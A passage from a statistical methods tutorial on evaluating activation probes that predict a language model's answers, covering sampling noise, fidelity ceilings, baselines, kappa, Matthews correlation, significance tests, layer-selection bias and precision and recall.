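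Sampling causes a worse problem in the error subset. Suppose the likelier answer is the correct one on every question in the example. The model still errs in 15% of cases, all of them on split questions where it happened to give the less likely answer. The best possible probe predicts the likelier answer, so it misses all of these errors and scores the same on this subset as an answer key would. Defining the error subset by the most frequent of several sampled answers avoids most of this problem, because the subset then mainly contains questions that the model usually gets wrong.

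Probes that read part of the reasoning have a higher ceiling, because that text already reflects some of the random choices. For these probes, $m(x)$ is the probability of the most likely answer given the question and the text so far. When fidelity rises during the reasoning, part of the rise may come from the answer becoming less random.

**A ceiling estimated from a few samples is too high on average.** With two possible answers, the ceiling is one minus the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed estimating this error by averaging the smaller of the two answer probabilities over the questions. Those probabilities usually have to come from a handful of samples, and Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimated error is then too low on average. With one sample per question, the most frequent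 answer always has a share of 100%. When the true answer probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, its average share is 0.746 with five samples and 0.712 with ten. More samples reduce the bias quickly for questions with a clear favourite and slowly for near ties.

To get an estimate that errs in the other direction, one can pick the most frequent answer in half of the samples and count how often it occurs in the other half. Apart from sampling error, the true ceiling lies between the two estimates.

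If the label is the full distribution, the natural score is log loss, another name for the cross-entropy used in training. For a probe that gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a \mid x)$, it is

$$L(x) = -\sum_a q(a \mid x)\,\log p(a \mid x).$$

This is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, but even then it isn't zero unless the model always gives the same answer. Subtracting the minimum leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

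$$D(x) = \sum_a q(a \mid x)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)},$$

which is zero for a perfect probe. Imagine a probe that picks the likeliest answer to every question in the example and always gives it a probability of 0.99. Its fidelity is 0.85, the maximum, but its average KL divergence is 0.39 (with natural logarithms), because it is far too confident about the split questions.

### How stable are models' answers?

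Sarfati and colleagues ran a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters ten times on each of 296 questions, at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the self-consistency they report fell from 65.9% to 30.1%, and the average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. But accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the individual labels are stable.

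They define self-consistency as the share of a question's runs that gave its most frequent answer, which would make it an estimate of $m(x)$, but their figures don't seem to fit that definition. If ten runs give 3.5 different answers on average, the most frequent answer must have an average share of at least 35%, though unreadable answers could lower this a bit. The figures would make more sense as the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed, so using them as a ceiling would be risky.

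Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured agreement between runs more directly. Their questions listed facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about 4 to 1,024 people and asked a yes/no question about the two at the ends. They sent each prompt twice, with little or no reasoning allowed. In a yes/no task, the agreement $A$ between two runs puts limits on the ceiling $C$:

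$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals the lower limit if every question is either completely stable or a coin toss, and the upper limit if all questions are equally unstable. Applied to Jiang and Zhai's figures, this gives:

| Model | Two runs agree | Ceiling on fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 0.84 to 0.91 |
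| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0% | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.1% | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 0.65 to 0.77 |

A fidelity of 0.77 would be poor for GPT-4.1 but about the best achievable for Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning can make answers more stable, even though it involves many more random choices. In a similar test, GPT-5.4's answers matched each other 90.3% of the time without reasoning and 98.8% with a medium amount, probably because reasoning let it solve nearly all of the questions.

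Rewording a prompt can also change the model's answer. When Jiang and Zhai rephrased the facts without changing the correct answer, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both versions only 87.9% of the time, compared with 96.4% for identical prompts. A label should therefore be used only with activations from the exact prompt that produced it.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) also found that small models vary more. They asked each MMLU-Redux question ten times and had the models answer immediately with a letter. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, gave the same letter at least nine times on 79% of questions. At a temperature of 1.0, it did so on 50%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 did so on 98% and 94% of questions, respectively.

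Most of the larger model's mistakes were stable as well. At a temperature of 1.0, it kept giving the same wrong answer on 16% of questions, while on 4% its answers varied and the most frequent one was wrong. For the smaller model, these figures were 7% and 29%. So a probe has a fair chance of predicting the larger model's errors, but many of the smaller model's errors are partly random.

More samples help, but they don't always settle which answer is most frequent. In *Route-Verify-Vote*, Xiao (2026) ran a Qwen model 16 times on 1,000 reasoning questions where the answer could be any combination of four options. All 16 runs agreed on 457 questions, and any two runs gave different answers to 214 questions on average. With more than two possible answers, the ceiling lies between $A$ and $\sqrt{A}$, here 0.79 and 0.89. Xiao then drew 16 more samples for the 201 questions where the top two answers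 were within six votes of each other. The most frequent answer changed on 33 of these questions, and on 29 of those 33 it had led by two votes or fewer.

Answers can vary even more when a question has no clearly correct answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models chose how to respond to escalating conflicts, with five runs per prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the runs included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option, so a single run gives a very noisy label for this kind of scenario.

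### Getting a label out of the text

Even a stable answer has to be found in the text, usually by a short program that looks for a pattern such as "(A)". The program finds nothing if the model doesn't follow the requested format or runs out of tokens while still reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions and failed to extract as many as 58 answers (12%) from a single model. Young left these out of the denominator when calculating accuracy. In Sarfati and colleagues' temperature experiment, the share of readable answers fell from 100% to 92% at the highest temperature.

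Leaving out cases can change a score considerably. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unreadable, and the probe matches 810 of the other 900:

| Treatment of the 100 unreadable answers | Fidelity |
|---|---:|
| Leave them out | 810 / 900 = 0.90 |
| Count them as misses | 810 / 1,000 = 0.81 |
| Rerun with a higher token limit; the probe matches 50 | 860 / 1,000 = 0.86 |

The last row is invented like the others, but the problem it shows is realistic. Questions on which the model runs out of tokens are likely to be hard, and the probe may do worse on them. The score of 0.90 describes only the questions that produced a readable answer. A paper can also use both conventions. Jiang and Zhai count invalid answers as wrong in their accuracy figures, but their agreement figures use only pairs in which both answers were readable. They disclose this, but a reader who combines the two figures could easily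 draw a wrong conclusion.

Refusals should be recorded separately from unreadable answers, because the text is readable and the model declined to answer. If the probe is meant to predict behaviour, "refuses" should be one of the possible labels. Dropping refusals removes a behaviour that many people want to predict, and grouping them with formatting failures makes that category hard to interpret. If a probe has no "refuses" label, its predictions on questions the model refused should count as errors.

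In multiple-choice tasks, the researcher also has to choose whether to record the letter of the model's answer or its content. The choice matters most when the options change order between samples. If there are four options and a model always picks "Paris", it will use each letter about a quarter of the time, so its answers will look random when counted by letter. A model that always picks A will look perfectly consistent by letter, even though the content of its answers is random. To find the most frequent answer across reshuffled samples, the researcher should count by content, unless the aim is to study the model's preference for a letter.

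With free-form answers, researchers also have to match different wordings of the same answer, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Sarfati and colleagues used a language model to do this. Any mistakes it makes become errors in the labels.

Finding the error subset or training a probe for correctness also requires grading the model's answers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found several faults in the labels for their own correctness probes, which they trained on Qwen3 models solving hard maths problems. The grader marked "true" as wrong where the answer key had "yes", and it rejected correct answers to some true-or-false questions because the key contained a letter. It also marked answers wrong when it couldn't read them. The paper counts these unreadable answers in two categories of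 failure, with 2,853 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2,994 for the 8-billion one.

These errors had a fairly small effect. Correcting the synonyms and letters changed the AUROC for predicting correctness by at most 0.004. The largest change was on problems that the 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved in reruns, where the share of its wrong answers that the probe had predicted would be right fell from 79.7% to 77.9%. Removing the unreadable answers didn't change the main pattern either.

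Removing every problem with a yes/no or letter answer was more disruptive. It eliminated 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers and made one estimate too uncertain to tell whether it fell short of a threshold set in advance. Correcting faulty labels where possible therefore seems better than removing every question that might have one.

Subhnil and colleagues' labels also depended on repeated runs. They classified failures by restarting the model from points in its reasoning, between 4 and 16 times per point, and checking how often it still reached the right answer. Two rounds of this covered the same 815 reasoning texts and gave different failure types for 84 of them. The researchers conclude that the highest score any predictor could reach against these labels is unknown.

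### What to report

A fidelity score should come with enough information to reconstruct the label:

- the exact prompt, temperature, token limit and number of samples, and how these samples became a label
- the agreement between two runs, or an estimate of the ceiling
- the numbers of readable answers, refusals and unreadable answers, with fidelity both over readable answers and over all questions
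- whether the label is a letter or the content of an option, and how the researcher matched different wordings of the same answer

If computing time is short, measuring agreement between runs is probably the best place to start. It takes one extra run per test question, which in a yes/no task is enough to give a rough range for the ceiling on the probe's accuracy.

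## Accuracy against chance and against the most common answer

In the invented example with 1,000 yes/no questions, the model answered yes to 800 and no to 200. The probe matched 780 of the yes answers and 80 of the no answers, for a fidelity of 0.86. Someone could also score fairly high on this test set without seeing the activations or even the questions, depending on how they guessed.

### Three kinds of guessing

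Say there are $k$ possible answers, and the model gives answer $c$ to a share $p_c$ of the test questions. In the example, $k = 2$ and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Three simple strategies have these expected accuracies:

- guessing uniformly, with the same probability for every answer: $1/k = 0.50$
- guessing in proportion to the model's outputs, which means saying yes at random 80% of the time: $\sum_c p_c^2 = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$
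- always giving the model's most common answer, here yes: $\max_c p_c = 0.80$

The same 0.86 is therefore 36, 18 or 6 points above the baseline, depending on which baseline is used. "Chance" can mean either of the first two, so "36 points above chance" isn't very informative unless the paper also gives the model's answer shares. The three baselines are equal if the model gives every answer equally often. Otherwise, the first is always the lowest and the third the highest. With two possible answers, the second and third baselines rise further above 0.50 as the outputs become more lopsided, but the gap between them grows only until the split reaches 75/25 and then shrinks.

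No strategy that ignores the questions has a higher expected accuracy than always giving the most common answer. If someone says yes with probability $q$ whatever the question is, their expected accuracy is

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, prove a more general result for randomly shuffled test cases. They show that a baseline called the Dutch Draw is the best classifier that ignores its input, for every measure that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. For accuracy, it amounts to always giving the more common answer. A probe should have to beat this baseline before anyone calls it a good predictor.

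### Whose most common answer?

The most common answer must be counted from the model's outputs, because these are the labels the probe is trying to match. Suppose the answer key for the 1,000 questions lists 500 yes and 500 no, and the model says yes to all of the first 500 and to 300 of the others. Always guessing yes then matches the model 80% of the time, so a probe with 86% accuracy beats this baseline by 6 points. Using the answer key instead would give a baseline of 50% and a misleading margin of 36 points.

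With an evenly split key, a model can only say yes more than half the time by making mistakes. If it gives its more common answer to a share $m$ of the questions, at least $m - 0.5$ of its answers are wrong, so

$$m \le 1.5 - a,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the majority baseline can't be above 0.60. Weaker models leave much more room. Gemma 2 2B got 62.2% of the logic questions right in Cox and colleagues' experiments when it was allowed to reason, so even with an evenly split key its majority baseline could be as high as 0.88. (They scored their probes by AUROC, which lopsided outputs don't inflate in this way.)

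It's best to pick the most common answer from the training questions and score it on the test questions. Picking it from the test questions makes the baseline slightly too high when the model's answers are split almost evenly. For example, if a model answers yes half the time in the long run, the more common answer in a set of 100 test questions has an average share of 0.54.

### Scores that correct for guessing

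Raw margins are hard to compare across tasks. Six points above a baseline of 0.80 is almost a third of the remaining distance to a perfect score, while six points above 0.50 is only 12% of it. The usual correction divides the margin by the largest margin possible,

$$\frac{F - B}{1 - B},$$

where $F$ is the fidelity and $B$ the baseline. The result depends heavily on the choice of $B$:

| Baseline | $B$ | Margin of the 0.86 | Corrected score |
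|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Guessing in proportion to the model's outputs | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| The probe's own predictions, shuffled | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Always yes | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The last row shows the **gain over the majority**, which is the share of the baseline's mistakes that the probe removes. Always saying yes makes 200 mistakes and the probe makes 140, so the gain is 30%. A probe that does worse than the baseline gets a negative gain. The same formula works with other baselines. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) use a competing probe's AUROC as the baseline and report how much of the gap between it and a perfect AUROC their own probe closes.

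The correction also helps compare tasks that have different numbers of answers. Sun and colleagues reached about 92% when predicting which of eight digits Gemma would write, against a baseline of 12.5%, which is a gain of 0.91. Their error detectors chose only between "correct" and "incorrect", so an accuracy of 90% against a baseline of 50% is a gain of 0.80. The two accuracies are close, but the error detectors left about twice as large a share of the baseline's mistakes.

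Gain over the majority is calculated as if a perfect score were possible. If the model's answers vary between runs and the ceiling on fidelity is 0.90, a probe can beat always saying yes by at most 10 points. The probe in the example gained 6 points, so dividing by $0.90 - 0.80$ instead of $1 - 0.80$ doubles its corrected score to 0.60.

**Cohen's kappa** uses the third baseline in the table. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it to measure how well two judges agree. It keeps the number of times each of them gave each answer and asks how often they would agree if they had given these answers to questions at random. The probe said yes to 900 questions and the model to 800, so

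$$P_e = 0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.74, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.46.$$

This baseline depends on the probe as well as the model. Two probes with the same fidelity on the same questions can have different kappas if one predicts yes more often.

The **Matthews correlation coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between the model's outputs and the probe's predictions, with yes written as 1 and no as 0. From the table of counts, one multiplies the two cells where they agree, subtracts the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

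$$\frac{780 \cdot 80 - 20 \cdot 120}{\sqrt{800 \cdot 200 \cdot 900 \cdot 100}} = 0.50.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no association and −1 if the probe is always wrong. It stays the same if yes and no are swapped in both the probe's predictions and the model's answers. The coefficient is undefined for a probe that always predicts the same answer, because its denominator is then zero.

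**Balanced accuracy** averages the recalls, the shares of the model's yes answers and of its no answers that the probe matched:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{780}{800} + \frac{80}{200}\right) = \frac{0.975 + 0.40}{2} = 0.69.$$

Any strategy that ignores the questions has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.50, however uneven the outputs are. Balanced accuracy weights both answers equally, even though the model gives one of them four times as often as the other.

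### Where the scores disagree

It helps to compare the original probe with a few other invented ones on the same 1,000 questions:

| Probe | Yes answers matched (of 800) | No answers matched (of 200) | Fidelity | Gain over majority | Kappa | Matthews | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (original) | 780 | 80 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 730 | 130 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
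| C | 660 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| D | 640 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Always yes | 800 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.50 |

Probes A, B and C each make 140 mistakes, so they have the same fidelity and gain over the majority. C scores highest on the other three measures because it finds every no answer. Someone who wants to flag rare behaviour would prefer C, but someone who considers all mistakes equally bad should have no preference.

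Probe D makes as many mistakes as always predicting yes would. But it finds 160 of the 200 no answers, which it couldn't do without information about the model's output. So a gain of zero doesn't show that the activations contain nothing useful. D predicts no too readily, and a stricter cutoff for predicting no might well raise its fidelity above 0.80.

Kappa can mislead when the model's answers are very lopsided. Suppose a probe matches 90% of the model's yes answers and 90% of its no answers. If the model says yes half the time, fidelity is 0.90 and kappa is 0.80. If the model says yes 95% of the time, fidelity stays at 0.90 but kappa falls to 0.43. Statisticians call this drop the prevalence paradox. For probes, I think the opposite problem is larger...

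a kappa of 0.43 looks respectable, although this probe does worse than always saying yes, which would score 0.95.

Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, found that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. They kept three cells of the table fixed and increased the fourth, which counted one kind of mistake. The Matthews correlation fell steadily, but kappa fell at first and then rose. In one example, the table has 10 matches for each answer, 50 mistakes of one kind and a growing number of the other. When that number goes from 100 to 1,000, the Matthews correlation drops from −0.74 to −0.82, while kappa rises from −0.62 to −0.10.

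They conclude that people shouldn't use kappa to compare classifiers in general, which seems a bit strong for probes. With two possible answers, adding mistakes of one kind can raise kappa only if it is already negative, meaning the probe does worse than its own shuffled predictions. When kappa is positive, it is never larger than the Matthews correlation, and the two are equal when both kinds of mistake are equally common, as for probe B. Still, the Matthews correlation avoids the reversal and is just as easy to compute. Papers should print the four counts in any case, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

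### Balancing the test set

Another way to handle a model that mostly answers yes is to balance the test set, keeping all 200 questions it answered no to and drawing 200 at random from the 800 it answered yes to. Always predicting yes then scores 0.50. The original probe should match about 195 of the yes answers and 80 of the no answers, or 275 out of 400, which is 0.69. Its balanced accuracy on the full set is also 0.69, so there is little reason to discard 600 questions.

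Balancing makes more sense when a random sample would contain hardly any of the rare answers. Sun and colleagues had this problem with Gemma's addition mistakes, so they had to collect more mistakes to test whether a probe could predict them.

But balanced accuracy is not the accuracy someone will get when using the probe. If the model says yes to a share $\pi$ of the questions it meets in use, and the probe's recalls stay the same, the fidelity will be

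$$F(\pi) = 0.975\,\pi + 0.40\,(1 - \pi).$$

If its recalls stay the same, the probe's accuracy is 0.69 when the model says yes half the time ($\pi = 0.5$), 0.86 at $\pi = 0.8$ and 0.946 at $\pi = 0.95$. The last figure is slightly below the 0.95 from always predicting yes, and the probe stops beating that baseline once the model says yes more than about 94% of the time. A researcher who reports only a balanced score should therefore add how often the model gives each answer in ordinary use. The recalls may also change, for example if the rare answers in the balanced set come from unusually easy questions.

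Balancing the training set makes the probe predict the rare answer more often, which usually raises balanced accuracy and can lower fidelity. Probe D shows what this might look like. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Precision and recall for each answer make those mistakes easier to see.

### Pooling datasets can hide the baseline

Suppose a researcher combines two datasets of 500 questions each. The model answers yes to 90% of the questions in the first and no to 90% in the second. The combined answers are evenly split, so the majority baseline is 0.50. A probe that only distinguishes between the datasets can reach an accuracy of 0.90 by predicting yes for every question in the first and no for every question in the second.

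This does not show up in any of the corrected scores. On the pooled questions, gain over the majority, kappa and the Matthews correlation are all 0.80, and balanced accuracy is 0.90. But within each dataset the probe always gives the same answer, so its gain is zero and its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

The solution is to compute the majority separately for each dataset and average the results by size. For datasets $d$ with $n_d$ questions each and $n$ in total, this gives

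$$B = \sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}\,\max_c\, p_{c,d},$$

where $p_{c,d}$ is the share of questions in dataset $d$ to which the model gave answer $c$. In the example, $B$ is 0.90 and the probe's margin disappears. The same check is worth doing for different types of question within one dataset, since the model may nearly always say yes to one type and no to another.

Probes can easily recognise datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to classify prompts from 18 datasets as malicious or harmless. Eleven of the datasets contained only one label, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from the model's activations was right 96.6% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the malicious-prompt probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test prompts came from datasets left out of training.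 Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Fomin's label described the prompt rather than the model's answer, but a probe for the model's answer could use the same shortcut. Datasets with a single label don't explain the whole drop, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of both labels. Holding out a whole dataset is a harder test than using separate baselines, because the probe is tested on an unfamiliar kind of question. A low score on that test could mean that the probe relied on recognising datasets, or that it doesn't transfer well.

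Pooling repeated responses across questions can cause the same problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, because every response to the same question gets the same score.

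They then tested several measures of a model's certainty in its own tokens on five reasoning models. Every measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at picking out the right responses to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, performance on the second task was close to chance. A probe that reads only the prompt can't do the second task, because it makes the same prediction for every response to a question. This is fine if the aim is to predict what the model usually answers. For a probe that reads the reasoning, it is important to also report how well it separates right from wrong responses to the same question.

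### How large does the margin have to be?

There is no fixed margin that makes a probe good, because a small improvement can be valuable in one application and useless in another. At a minimum, the margin should be larger than one would expect from the luck of the test questions. A confidence interval gives an idea of how much luck could matter. For a fidelity $F$ measured on $n$ questions, the Wilson interval is

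$$\frac{F + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{F(1-F)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the probe's 0.86, it runs from 0.84 to 0.88 with 1,000 questions and from 0.78 to 0.91 with 100. Sun and colleagues' 92% on 240 test sums has an interval from 0.88 to 0.95, far above their baseline of 12.5%.

Many people use the simpler interval $F \pm z\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, which comes from the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The simple interval's width shrinks to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. If a probe matches 50 out of 50 outputs, the simple interval runs from 1 to 1, while the Wilson interval goes down to 0.93. This problem is likely in small error subsets.

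Balanced accuracy is less certain than fidelity on the same questions, because half of it depends on the few questions where the model gave the rarer answer. In the example, its 95% margin of error is about ±0.03 with 1,000 questions. With 100 questions, only 20 of which the model answered "no", the margin grows to ±0.11.

All these intervals assume that the test questions are independent. If a test set contains 16 variants of each puzzle, as Sion's did, the probe's predictions for those variants will tend to be right or wrong together, and the intervals will be too narrow. One can instead resample whole puzzles with replacement many times and see how much the score varies. Neither method shows how much the score depends on which questions the probe was trained on. Measuring that requires retraining the probe on different questions.

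**A paired test is better for comparing a probe with a baseline.** Both are scored against the same outputs, so the questions on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to tell them apart. The original probe and always saying yes differ on 100 questions. The probe is right on 80 of them, where it correctly predicted no, and wrong on 20, where it should have said yes. If the two were equally good, one would expect about 50 each way. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

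$$\chi^2 = \frac{(80 - 20)^2}{80 + 20} = 36.$$

A value this large would occur about twice in a billion tests if there were no real difference. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 4 to 8 points.

With 100 test questions and the same proportions, the probe gains 8 questions and loses 2. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses McNemar's test to compare classifiers, switches from the formula above to the binomial distribution when fewer than 20 cases differ. The chance that ten fair coin tosses come out at least as lopsided as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

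$$p = 2 \cdot \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{1024} \approx 0.11.$$

So the same 6-point margin is overwhelming evidence with 1,000 questions and weak evidence with 100.

This exact version of the test gives p-values that are somewhat too large when samples are small. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here that gives a p-value of 0.065, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the mid-p version for comparing yes/no scores on 15 to 100 items, and the Wilson interval for single scores.

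A researcher would need roughly 215 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like this one at the 0.05 level. The number would be higher if the probe disagreed with the baseline more often but had the same margin over it. A non-significant result on a small test set therefore doesn't show that the probe is useless.

### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the highest score. Even if no layer contains any information about the model's answer, one of the probes will usually do better than chance on the test questions by luck. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate how far above chance the highest score would be by luck alone. They were studying the choice of the best prompt from many, but the same calculation applies to layers.

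Suppose $t$ classifiers guess uniformly and independently on $n$ questions. Let $P(k)$ be the probability that one of them gets at most $k$ right, which comes from the binomial distribution. The best of them gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, with probability $P(k)^t$. Its expected accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\bigl[P(k)^t - P(k-1)^t\bigr].$$

On yes/no questions, the best of ten classifiers that guess at random typically scores 0.575 on a set of 100 questions. If probes on 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 0.50, the best typically scores about 0.57 on 200 questions. Using more questions greatly reduces this effect. With 1,000 questions, it would take over 10,000 random classifiers for the best to typically reach 0.575.

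A random classifier gets at least 120 of 200 yes/no questions right about 0.3% of the time, but the best of 32 random classifiers does so about 9% of the time. An accuracy of 0.60 at the best of 32 layers therefore isn't strong evidence that a probe does better than chance.

In each of 288 experiments with six language models, Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of example questions in the prompt and picked the set with the highest accuracy. That accuracy was above the standard chance baseline in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those it was no higher than the best accuracy expected from as many random guessers as there were sets.

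Layers aren't independent, however, because each one adds to the same residual stream, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. Thirty-two layers therefore give fewer chances for a lucky score than 32 independent guessers, and 0.57 is probably too high a baseline. A more realistic baseline comes from shuffling the labels, training probes at all layers, recording the best score, and repeating this many times. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) made a similar comparison for a probe that predicts when a 70-billion-parameter model will give an unusual kind of response. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward it was higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels. Comparing the peak with the best layer of each shuffled run would also account for having picked the best layer.

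Cox and colleagues report the layer that scored best on the test questions. This inflates their results, but too little to explain them. With 500 test questions split evenly between the two answers, the best of 26 independent probes guessing at random would have an average AUROC of about 0.55. Their lowest score was 0.688, on logic questions with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

The measured inflation from reporting the peak layer's score varies a lot. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and compared the peak with the score at a layer chosen on other data. The average difference per task was between 0.001 and 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, found a larger effect. Choosing the layer on validation data gave scores below the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.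 In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final one when chosen on the test data but did worse when chosen on validation data.

A separate validation set solves the problem if there are enough questions. With only a few hundred, nested cross-validation uses them more efficiently:

1. Divide the questions into, say, five groups and set one aside for testing.
2. Choose the layer by cross-validation within the other four groups, along with any other settings such as the penalty on large weights.
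3. Train a probe at that layer on all four groups and score it on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this with each group as the test group and average the five scores.

The chosen layer may differ from one round to the next, so the average is an estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than for any particular layer. Tuning a classifier and scoring it on the same folds biases the error estimate. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested nested cross-validation as a remedy on artificial data, including data with no difference between the classes.

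Skipping nested cross-validation doesn't always do harm. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that predict correctness, and the ordinary AUROC was 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another. This is only weak evidence that skipping the nested version is safe, because the ordinary version used one fixed setting instead of choosing the setting with the best score, and the results varied by 0.04 or more between folds.

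The choice of layer can also be handled more simply. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tried all 32 layers and chose one by cross-validation on the training set, so the test sets didn't influence the choice. Rubin and colleagues read their probe at layer 24 for every stage of the model's training, which kept the comparison between stages fair. Ashuach and colleagues averaged AUROC over every fifth layer. This avoids choosing a layer, but the average will usually be lower than the AUROC of a probe at a good layer.

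Choosing the best model, dataset, token position or type of probe inflates results in the same way as choosing the best layer. If none of the probes works, testing 20 combinations at the 0.05 level will produce about one false positive on average. Ashuach and colleagues applied the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. A reader can make a rough version of this correction by multiplying a paper's lowest p-value by the number of combinations tested.

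## Precision and recall for each answer

The probe in the 1,000-question example made 140 mistakes. It predicted yes on 120 questions where the model answered no, and no on 20 questions where the model answered yes. Fidelity depends only on the total number of mistakes, while precision and recall for each answer show how the mistakes are split between these two kinds.

Both measures describe one answer at a time, with the model's output as the reference. For an answer $c$,

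$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions where probe and model both give } c}{\text{questions where the probe predicts } c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{questions where probe and model both give } c}{\text{questions where the model gives } c}.$$

Low precision means that the probe often predicts an answer the model doesn't give, which is a false alarm. Low recall means that the probe often misses the answer when the model does give it. In the example, the numbers are:

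| Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 780 / 900 = 0.867 | 780 / 800 = 0.975 |
| No | 80 / 100 = 0.80 | 80 / 200 = 0.40 |

When the probe predicts no, it is right four times out of five. But it misses 120 of the model's 200 no answers, or 60%. Its fidelity is still 0.86 because only a fifth of the model's answers are no.

In textbook terms, the answer of interest is "positive", a false alarm is a "false positive" and a miss is a "false negative". For a probe that predicts the model's output, "false" means only that the probe and the model disagree. Suppose the correct answer to a question is no. If the probe predicts no and the model mistakenly answers yes, the prediction is a false positive for "no", even though it is the correct answer to the question.

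Swapping the probe's predictions and the model's outputs exchanges precision and recall. If the probe's 100 "no" predictions are the reference, the model matches 80 of them, so 0.80 becomes the recall for "no" and 0.40 the precision. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses this symmetry to write precision as the recall of the transposed table. The two measures are easy to confuse because table layouts differ. The 1,000-question table has one row for each answer the model gave, so recall is computed along the rows and precision down the columns, whereas Opitz puts the predictions in the rows. Accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation are the same either way, so checking them won't reveal a mix-up.

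The uncertainty in precision and recall can also differ a lot. Recall for "no" is based on the 200 questions the model answered "no" to, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.33 to 0.47. Precision for "no" is based on the 100 questions where the probe predicted "no", and its interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87. If the model had answered "no" only 20 times and the probe had predicted 8 of these correctly, recall would still be 0.40, but its interval would run from 0.22 to 0.61.

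### F1 and the choice of positive answer

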